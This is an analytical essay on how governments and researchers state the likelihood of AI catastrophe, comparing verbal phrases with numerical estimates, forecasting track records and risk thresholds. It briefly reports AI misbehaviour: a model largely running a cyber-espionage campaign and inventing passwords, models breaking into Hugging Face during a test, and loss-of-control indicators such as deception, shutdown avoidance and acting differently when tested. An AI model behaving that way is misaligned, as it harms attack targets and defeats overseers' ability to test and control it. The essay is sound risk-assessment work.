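Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but leave readers with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 15%. But when the researchers asked them to finish a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 21% of those who saw "a small possibility".

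"Unlikely" also made scientists seem to disagree. In the same experiment, 53% of participants thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In a later experiment, readers inferred more agreement among scientists from the range "10–33%" alone than from "unlikely".

The choice of phrase may affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". In their own research on concern about climate change, they found no difference between the wordings in one experiment, but in another, people were more concerned after reading a temperature forecast worded in positive terms than one worded in negative terms.

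If these results carry over to AI, a minister who reads that many experts find an existential threat "highly unlikely" will tend to think of reasons it won't happen. "Non-zero likelihood", which the House of Lords committee used alongside "remote chance", draws attention to the possibility that it will. The committee meant to calm people, but in the Lords debate recorded in Hansard, one peer quoted "non-zero likelihood", remarked that it "apparently means a remote chance", and called the committee's finding "not very reassuring".

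### What readers can take from the phrases about AI

The table gives the range a careful reader could fairly take from each phrase. Some phrases were not in the quiz, so these ranges are partly judgement.

| Phrase | Where officials used it | Fair range |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | GO-Science on an existential threat, 2023 | Anything above zero |
| Very low likelihood | GO-Science on many experts' view of that threat | Above zero to about 10% |
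| Remote chance | Lords committee on existential risk, 2024 | Above zero to 5% with the yardstick, up to 20% without it |
| Experts disagree | International AI Safety Report on loss of control, in various wordings | Zero to 100% |

Readers infer odds even from words meant to give none. Kent offers the best defence of one such phrase, "cannot rule out". Analysts sometimes have a duty to report a danger when they know only that it is neither certain nor impossible. Kent thought they should then call it "possible" and stop, so that readers would make contingency plans without being misled about the odds. But in the CIA's survey, the most common reading of "possibly" was 50% among both analysts and policymakers, and only about half of each group gave an answer within ten points of that. In Kucharski's quiz, the median for "could happen" was 40%.

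GO-Science still expresses likelihood in words. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, its 2026 scenarios include the finding that AI could "cause serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene. One reader may take "could" as a formality and another as close to an even chance.

The closest phrase to "very low likelihood" that Juanchich and colleagues tested was "the likelihood is low", which people took to mean about 18%. Adding "very" should lower that estimate considerably, as should GO-Science's remark that the experts saw "few plausible routes" to such a disaster. An upper limit of 10% seems fair, but a reader who set the limit at 1% would have understood the sentence just as well.

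IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quoted the Lords committee's judgement that the disaster was "highly likely" not to happen within ten years, but gave no percentages. Most people in the quiz put "highly likely" between 75 and 95%, which leaves a 5 to 25% chance of the disaster. So even without the yardstick, few readers would infer a chance as low as 1%.

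The phrase "experts disagree" contains no probability. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government mentions experts who think some of the risks are "overstated", which is slightly more informative because it gives a direction. But the word doesn't show how low those experts' own estimates are, since an expert who thinks 50% is overstated may believe 20%, and one who thinks 1% is overstated may believe one in a million.

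### One in a million and one in 20

Printing the range beside the phrase is not enough for the yardstick's lowest category, because "remote chance (0–5%)" covers both one in a million and one in 20. If the harm is human extinction, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than seasonal flu causes in a typical year, while a one-in-20 chance means 400 million. A government could reasonably do very little about the first risk but would have to treat the second as one of its most urgent problems.

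Other official scales also fail to distinguish between very small probabilities. The American scale that Wintle and colleagues tested defines "remote" as 1 to 5%, according to Mandel and Irwin, and has no phrase for anything smaller. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the UN's climate panel and the European Food Safety Authority have separate bands for probabilities below 1% and above 99%. That is an improvement, but "below 1%" still includes probabilities that differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. The UK's National Risk Register divides low probabilities more finely than the other scales, but its lowest band still runs from zero to 0.2%.

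Adding more phrases won't solve the problem of conveying very small probabilities in words. Of the 19 phrases in the quiz, "almost no chance" received the lowest estimates, with a median of 2%, which is 20,000 times one in a million. The EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers in earlier research also overestimated low probabilities. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, but warn that people may struggle to remember more than seven categories.

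A scale for extinction would therefore need numbers as its labels, and bands that grow by multiplication instead of addition. The yardstick could keep its upper six phrases and split "remote chance" like this:

| Band | Expected deaths if the harm is extinction |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Fewer than 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 to 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 800,000 to 80 million |
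| 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 | 80 million to 400 million |

Each band would also need a time period, because a 1 in 1,000 chance every year adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

A survey that uses such a scale should show people the bands instead of asking for a percentage. Kucharski found that more than half the answers in the quiz were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one person in five rounded every answer. People who round to the nearest 5% can't give an answer between zero and 5%. This may partly explain why the median in Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was exactly 5%.

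An assessor who thinks nobody knows enough about AI to choose between these bands can spread the estimate over several of them, but the result won't be a tiny probability. Someone who thinks that one in a million and one in 20 are equally good guesses should act on the average, which is about 2.5%, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing. For extinction, that is 200 million expected deaths. So an official who writes "remote chance" with no idea where in the band the probability falls is describing a much larger risk than the phrase suggests.

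## Do disagreement and thin evidence justify giving no figure?

Words convey less than numbers, but officials might still be right to leave a number out if nobody has a trustworthy one. The main difficulties cited in the International AI Safety Report are disagreement among experts and the scarcity of research on the gravest risks. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that past forecasts about AI have often been wrong and that many people who offer figures have commercial interests at stake.

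All four difficulties are real, but a public body can still give figures without settling on a single official p(doom). It can publish a range, report the spread of opinion, or estimate the probability of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

### Disagreement among experts

The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" and gave no figure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that passage and treats the disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk.

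Officials are right to be wary of reducing divided opinion to one number. Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Here are three common ways to combine their estimates, and what happens if one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Method | The four estimates | If the lowest were 0.001% | If the highest were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.5% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
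| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

With four experts, the median is halfway between the middle two estimates, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of the four estimates multiplied together. If the harm is human extinction, the same four estimates imply about 520 million expected deaths using the average and about 140 million using the geometric mean.

The average suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but it depends heavily on the highest estimate. The geometric mean gives the same weight to a tenfold difference anywhere on the scale, which makes sense for very small probabilities, but a single answer of zero, which several of Chuck Schumer's guests gave, makes the result zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are, but it can depend on which experts are asked. Adding a fifth expert would move it from 3% to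 5% if that expert said 5%, or to 1% if they said 1%.

A public body can avoid most of this by publishing all four estimates. With 400 experts, it could publish the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers, and how many experts gave very high or very low ones. Readers who prefer another method could then see roughly how much it would change the result.

A range of expert opinion isn't a margin of error, though, because the truth may lie outside it if all the experts make the same mistake. The range may also be too wide to help a planner much, like RAND's range for nuclear war, but a planner who saw it would at least know not to rely on any one estimate.

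### Thin evidence

People who study forecasting have made the best case for caution. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were and short-term events are an uncertain guide to long-run outcomes. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 can't learn from their errors within months, as an election forecaster can.

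Disagreement and thin evidence are a strong reason to have low confidence in any long-run figure, but a phrase such as "remote chance" is based on the same evidence.

A public body can get around part of the problem by asking about the steps to a catastrophe, as risk modellers do. Bengio's 2025 edition gives two conditions for loss of control: AI systems would need the abilities to undermine human control, and they would have to use them. Suppose two experts both think there is a 2% chance of this within ten years, but for different reasons:

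| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains the abilities | 80% | 4% |
| People lose control, if AI has the abilities | 2.5% | 50% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

A survey of only the total would show A and B in perfect agreement. But if tests find in three years that AI has the abilities, A's estimate rises to 2.5% and B's to 50%. Officials who had asked about both steps would know in advance that this result should worry some of their advisers far more than others. Testers can also check the first step, at least partly, long before any loss of control.

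Another option is to ask about smaller disasters that may happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031.

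The experts' forecast implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031, so some evidence about the forecast will be available before 2050. The number of deaths is close to the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, whose drafters used no probabilities. These estimates also rest on thin evidence, but they show that forecasters can give a probability for a harm of the size that legislators chose.

### Forecasters with something to gain

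GO-Science and the Lords committee both warned about commercial interests. Their warnings are good reasons to ask who made an estimate, but they also apply to estimates given in words. The committee's own "not likely" rested partly on evidence from AI companies. A biased number is easier to detect than a biased phrase because people can compare the number with other estimates and sometimes with events.

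A public body can report the estimates of different groups separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and members of the public 35%. Most superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI, yet their estimate was higher than the experts', so it is hard to dismiss the experts' figure as self-interested promotion. The comparison lets an official look for the effect of commercial interests instead of assuming it, though it doesn't show which group is right.

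Ignoring people with a stake in AI can also mean ignoring good forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about progress, while superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. An official who had listened only to people with no stake in AI would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Company leaders have an advantage in forecasting progress because they know their own plans and help decide how fast AI develops, but they have no similar advantage in predicting what criminals will do with it.

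Besides money, the way a survey recruits people can bias its results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose 421 participants came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. People who follow such a newsletter are probably more worried than most AI researchers. A government that wanted a representative range of estimates would have to make the effort to recruit people who don't find the subject interesting.

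### Did the official forecasts come true?

GO-Science's complaint that forecasters often misjudge technology applies to governments too. Most official statements about AI catastrophe can't be checked because they have no date, but the UK government's 2023 security assessment (Annex B) and the Lords committee's 2024 report contain a few that do:

| Event | Official rating | Result by early December 2026 |
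|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 (Annex B) | Unlikely (25–35%) | No reported case by the end of 2025 |
| Open-source models become more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 (Annex B) | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen |
| AI causes a catastrophe in the UK by February 2027 (Lords committee) | "Not likely" (no range given) | None, with two months left |
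| AI causes an existential catastrophe by February 2027 (Lords committee) | "Almost certain" not to happen (0–5% chance that it does, on the yardstick) | None, with two months left |

The hacking forecast nearly proved wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 targets that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six key points in each campaign. Claude also made up some of the passwords it reported finding, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to full automation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans,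 report finds*.

The forecast's wording makes it harder to score. "Fully automate computer hacking" could mean a single attack without human help or the automation of everything hackers do. "By 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. As far as anyone knows, the forecast holds on all these readings, but an attack that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in any report.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, makes a more precise forecast. It rates "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as unlikely to 2027 and adds that skilled people will have to stay involved. In July 2026, two OpenAI models in a test environment broke into Hugging Face, which might already count against the forecast. That depends on whether the break-in was "advanced", and whether it was an attack at all if nobody intended it. The forecast would be easier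 to score if the NCSC had settled such questions in advance.

The forecast about open models is much clearer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models lagged 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) Casper and Mindermann cite a newer Epoch AI estimate that the lag averaged about three months. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also describes a shrinking gap. The size of the gap depends on the measure, but closed models stayed ahead on all of these measures.

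Anyone checking the Lords committee's forecast of no catastrophe could easily confirm thousands of deaths in the UK, but would find it harder to decide whether AI had caused them. If a gang used AI for some steps of an attack that cut off the electricity supply, reasonable people could disagree about whether it was an AI catastrophe. The forecast about existential risk has a different problem. If it had been wrong, there might be nobody left to check it, so anyone who does will almost certainly find that it was right.

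### What one result can show

All four forecasts look good so far, but this is weak evidence that the probabilities were right. A reader in 2023 might have thought that 30% and 3% were equally believable estimates for fully automated hacking. If 30% was right, there was a 70% chance it wouldn't happen, and if 3% was right, a 97% chance. Since it hasn't happened, the reader should now favour the 3% estimate, but only by 58 to 42. If it had happened, the reader should have favoured the 30% estimate by 91 to 9.

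Three years without a catastrophe are even less informative about existential risk. A reader who initially thought a 10% and a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe within three years equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by about 53 to 47. The Lords committee may well have been right, but this is weak evidence for its view.

A large batch of forecasts is more useful. If an office rates 20 unrelated events as "unlikely", about six should happen. If none do, the office has almost certainly been using "unlikely" for events much less probable than 25 to 35%. The NCSC could build such a record, since its 2025 assessment contains more than 20 judgements that use the yardstick's terms.

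Many of those judgements would be hard to score, though. One is that there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems "becoming more vulnerable to advanced threat ...". Annex B has vaguer statements, such as the claim that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026. Nobody can score that, because the UK government didn't say how large a proportion it meant, and "could" allows for either result.

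### Forecasters who gave numbers

Forecasters who used numbers have a longer record, and much of it is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports early results from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. By the time of the analysis, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

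| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the probability yardstick, the superforecasters had rated the Olympiad result a "remote chance". The experts' 8.6% falls in a gap between two phrases.

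The participants were too cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The true figure was about 10,000 tonnes. An official therefore can't correct for forecasters' errors by assuming that all technology arrives sooner than they predict.

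The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. But the no-change rule is no help with catastrophes, because it always predicts that none will happen and is right every year until one does.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a large improvement. This is a good reason to ask many people, even though the median is a poor summary when they disagree as much as the four experts above.

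The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey did better on AI, perhaps because they followed it closely and only had to look one year ahead. At the end of 2024, when the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 2%, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24%, which may have helped some of them. They underestimated the score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues used in their ransomware model (62% forecast, 82% actual), and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

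Three of the survey's questions were closer to the subject of official risk assessments. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| Risk area | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

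These forecasts imply a 12% chance that all three changes would happen, if the changes were independent. They probably weren't, since a more capable model can be more dangerous in several ways at once, so the miss is less striking than the 12% suggests. It still suggests that even worried people were a little slow to expect dangerous abilities. But a company's rating doesn't measure harm, and none of these results show how many attacks the models made possible.

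The errors grew when forecasters looked further ahead. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic about AI's progress than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

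Forecasts of the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

GO-Science was therefore right that numerical forecasts of AI are often wrong. But because these forecasters gave numbers and dates, anyone can see how far off they were and in which direction. Todd says that he corrected two mistakes in his method by the end of 2025 and made better forecasts afterwards. If an official had written in 2024 that experts disagreed about how good AI would become at mathematics, the statement would have been correct, but the official would have learned nothing from the result.

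### From the pace of AI to the chance of catastrophe

The tournament gives little reason to think that people who underestimated how fast AI would improve also underestimated its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100 and found almost no correlation. So far, participants who expected disaster have been about as accurate as those who didn't. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a relationship could still appear as more questions are resolved.

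The pace of AI matters in a more direct way, because forecasters think that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave these answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
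| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and believes that there is a 20% chance of rapid progress and an 80% chance of slow progress. Their overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If the results of the last two years lead them to give rapid progress a 60% chance, their estimate of a catastrophe rises to 6.8%. That is nearly double their earlier estimate, though they have learned nothing new about whether AI systems will turn against people or whether criminals will misuse those systems. This calculation leaves out rates of progress between slow and rapid.

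High benchmark scores don't fully justify such a change, though. The rapid scenario includes physical work, and an AI model can solve mathematics problems without being able to repair a boiler. The lack of a large effect on jobs or GDP is also some evidence that AI isn't yet close to replacing people at most tasks.

The 10% and the 2% could also be wrong, and no mathematics benchmark can test them, because they depend partly on how governments respond. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others didn't. Someone who was right about the speed of AI progress may know no more than anyone else about how a parliament would react to the first serious accident.

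So the record of 2024 to 2026 is a reason to raise some estimates of the risk of catastrophe but not others. An expert who thought in 2023 that the risk was very low because powerful AI was 50 years away should now think it is higher. An expert who expected rapid progress but trusted developers to keep AI under control has less reason to change their mind. GO-Science reported that many experts saw a "very low likelihood" of an existential threat, but not how many held each of these views, so readers can't tell how many of those judgments are out of date.

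## Does policy need a figure?

Governments could justify safety research, tests and incident reports without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because these measures cost little compared with the damage it would cause. Other decisions depend on that probability, and officials who won't estimate it will struggle to defend whatever they choose.

Officials can tell whether a decision needs a more exact figure by working out the best choice at the lowest and highest estimates they find credible. If the choice is the same at both, they don't need one.

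| Decision | Would a probability change it? |
|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Not whether to fund it, but how much |
| Require tests before release | Rarely, while tests are cheap compared with the model |
| Collect incident reports | No, and the reports would improve later estimates |
| Stop a release | Yes |
| Apply a limit on acceptable risk | Yes, because someone has to check whether a model meets it |
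| Rank AI against pandemics | Yes, though a broad range may be enough |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the International AI Safety Report, would mostly limit governments to the first three. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". They oppose restricting AI development, partly because a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

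That is a fair principle about the burden of proof, but applying it still requires judging likelihood. A reader commented under the essay that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that cheap measures may not be enough if the chance of disaster is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also judge likelihood without giving a number when they write that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk).

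Governments sometimes force models off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the government's handling of the matter. Officials can take such a step on national security grounds without publishing a risk estimate, but customers then can't judge whether the danger justified losing the product.

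### A release rule

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a law forbids the release of any AI model that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. A regulator asks a panel of experts about a new model, and their answers might fall into either of these ranges:

| Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | No release, whichever expert is right |
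| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | Release or no release, depending on who is right |

In the top row, the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, but even the lowest is ten times the limit, so the regulator can stop the release without settling the disagreement. In the bottom row, the estimates range from a tenth of the limit to 500 times the limit, so the decision depends on which estimate is right. A regulator who knows only that experts disagree can't tell which row applies.

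The law would also have to specify how to combine the estimates. If 499 experts say 1 in 100,000 and one says 1 in 20, the average is just over the limit and the median is far below it, so the choice of method would determine whether one very worried expert could block the model.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cautious approach for studies that measure how much a model helps attackers. Developers can check whether the upper end of the study's margin of error is below the threshold, and they should collect more data if the margin overlaps it. A regulator could treat the bottom row the same way, by delaying the release and investigating why the experts disagree. But the delay could last for years if no test can settle the question.

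Real estimates can fall on both sides of such a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The regulator couldn't use these estimates directly, because they cover all AI rather than one model, and extinction rather than a smaller disaster.

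### How much risk is acceptable

Evidence about how large a risk is cannot determine how much risk people should accept. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have chosen very different limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. All of these limits are stricter than the invented limit of 1 in 10,000.

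Some regulators set two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, companies in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Two limits would help an AI regulator whose estimates are rough, because a model in the middle range would need more safeguards instead of an immediate ban.

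Ranking AI against other dangers takes less precision. The UK government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 5 to 25% within five years. An AI disaster that would kill 100 times as many people would have the same expected deaths at a probability of 0.05 to 0.25%. Officials who were confident that the chance was above or below that range could rank the two without knowing the exact figure. Koessler and colleagues see such comparisons as an advantage of measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, because they help governments and companies divide safety spending consistently.

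Some treaties avoid the calculation by banning a danger outright. Jackson and colleagues mention the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines as models for "red lines" in AI. But an inspector can recognise a landmine, whereas a general-purpose AI model may give the same knowledge to a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, so someone still has to decide which models are dangerous enough to ban.

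### Capability thresholds

Public bodies and researchers have proposed several substitutes for a probability of catastrophe. The most common is the capability threshold, which AI companies already use to decide when a model needs more safeguards.

Deciding where to set a threshold still requires a judgement of likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if attackers have no access to the model. Raman and colleagues concede that giving novices knowledge about biological or nuclear weapons might be tolerable if their chance of success were near zero, perhaps because they couldn't get the materials. Without reliable estimates of that chance, Raman and colleagues set their thresholds conservatively. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes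 the chance is high enough to matter.

The same test score can also mean different levels of risk. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only approved customers can use. The assessed risk also depends on what the model is compared with. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many companies compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If each new model added 20% to the risk from the one before, the risk would be about 2.5 times as high after five models, even if every step looked small.

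Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using a risk model to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that amount. Because risk estimates are unreliable, they want the estimates to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that, as of late 2025, none of the companies it evaluated expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. For misuse, xAI set a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but this figure, like those in the state laws, limited the size of the harm and not its likelihood.

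Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put companies' thresholds on a common scale. For misuse, they estimate how much expected harm AI adds, with the same kind of calculation as Murray and colleagues' ransomware model. Their results vary by subject:

- **Cyber attacks:** They could make the calculation, but many inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They start from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion.
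- **Biological attacks:** They found too little evidence to justify a number.
- **AI that automates AI research:** They don't estimate harm at all, and propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving.

Anterola and colleagues say that their cyber calculation doesn't determine whether a company should release a model. But it lets an outsider see which guess matters most and replace it when better data arrive. That is difficult when a company's threshold is stated only as "sufficient uplift".

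### Warning indicators

Some researchers propose watching for signs of loss of control, as intelligence agencies watch for signs of war. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and combines them into warning levels. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, at Level 1 they appear only in research, and at Level 3 several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At Level 5 human controls have failed and the harm is widespread.

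The levels mostly measure what people have observed and where. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research and products in use. By their definitions, this rules out the two lowest levels. But how worried a government should be depends on how often the same indicators would appear even if AI were going to stay under control.

Suppose an official estimates a 10% chance of loss of control, and a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if control is going to fail. If the sign also has an 80% chance of appearing when control is going to hold, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 11%. If that second chance is only 10%, seeing the sign should raise the estimate to 50%. An official who decides what to do at Level 3 has to make a judgement like this, even without writing it down.

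*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes looking for these signs in publicly available information, compares the warning levels with a three-part scale from the research group Apollo Research. Apollo's scale runs from limited deviations, through severe harm that people can contain, but only with difficulty, to permanent loss of control. It measures how bad an event is, while most of the warning levels measure how widespread the evidence is. Neither gives the chance of moving from one level to the next. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which sets out Apollo's scale, doesn't estimate how likely any particular ability is to lead to loss of control.

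Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do use a probability to argue for action, writing that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They don't claim that the chance is 5%, so someone who puts it at 0.01% could accept the argument and still give loss of control a low priority.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines one common type, the "inability" argument, for cyber attacks. In this argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't cause the harm even if someone wants it to.

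A reviewer can judge how well the evidence supports the claim, but tests rarely prove that a model can't do something. Casper and Mindermann write that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model might do. Suppose a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials. The testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, but at a million uses a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times. To lower that limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Both results hold only if the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

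The developer and regulator then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some researchers want safety cases to address this by arguing that the probability of catastrophe is below an agreed limit while the model is in use. Such a safety case needs a probability. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety, because they were meant for mature technologies and can't rule out unknown dangers.

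*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also points out that if the harm from an existential catastrophe counts as infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the risk infinite. The paper suggests that the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard eases this problem, but the standard weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, and no cost is too high to prevent infinite harm. The standard works only if the regulator treats the harm as finite, for example by counting the eight billion people now alive, and has some idea of how much the safeguard lowers the probability.

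### How people could misuse a figure

People may misuse an estimate, which is a good reason for officials not to publish it. Campaigners could use a high figure to demand drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development, although they think nobody has a sound method for estimating that risk. A minister could use a low figure as an excuse to do nothing, for example by describing a 0.1% chance of extinction as 99.9% safe, even though it means eight million expected deaths.

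People can also read the same figure in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. An official figure would also enter a confusing public debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%.

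Companies would have their own reason to misuse estimates if a law set a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors estimate separate steps towards a disaster, which would make it harder for any one of them to aim for a convenient overall figure. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

These dangers are a reason to publish the event, the period and the range of estimates together, and to say which decision the estimates are meant to inform. Officials can also announce the level of risk they would accept before they see an estimate. Koessler and colleagues think this would make it harder for companies to call a risk acceptable in hindsight. A minister who had promised to stop any release with a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 couldn't later present an estimate of 1 in 1,000 as reassuring.
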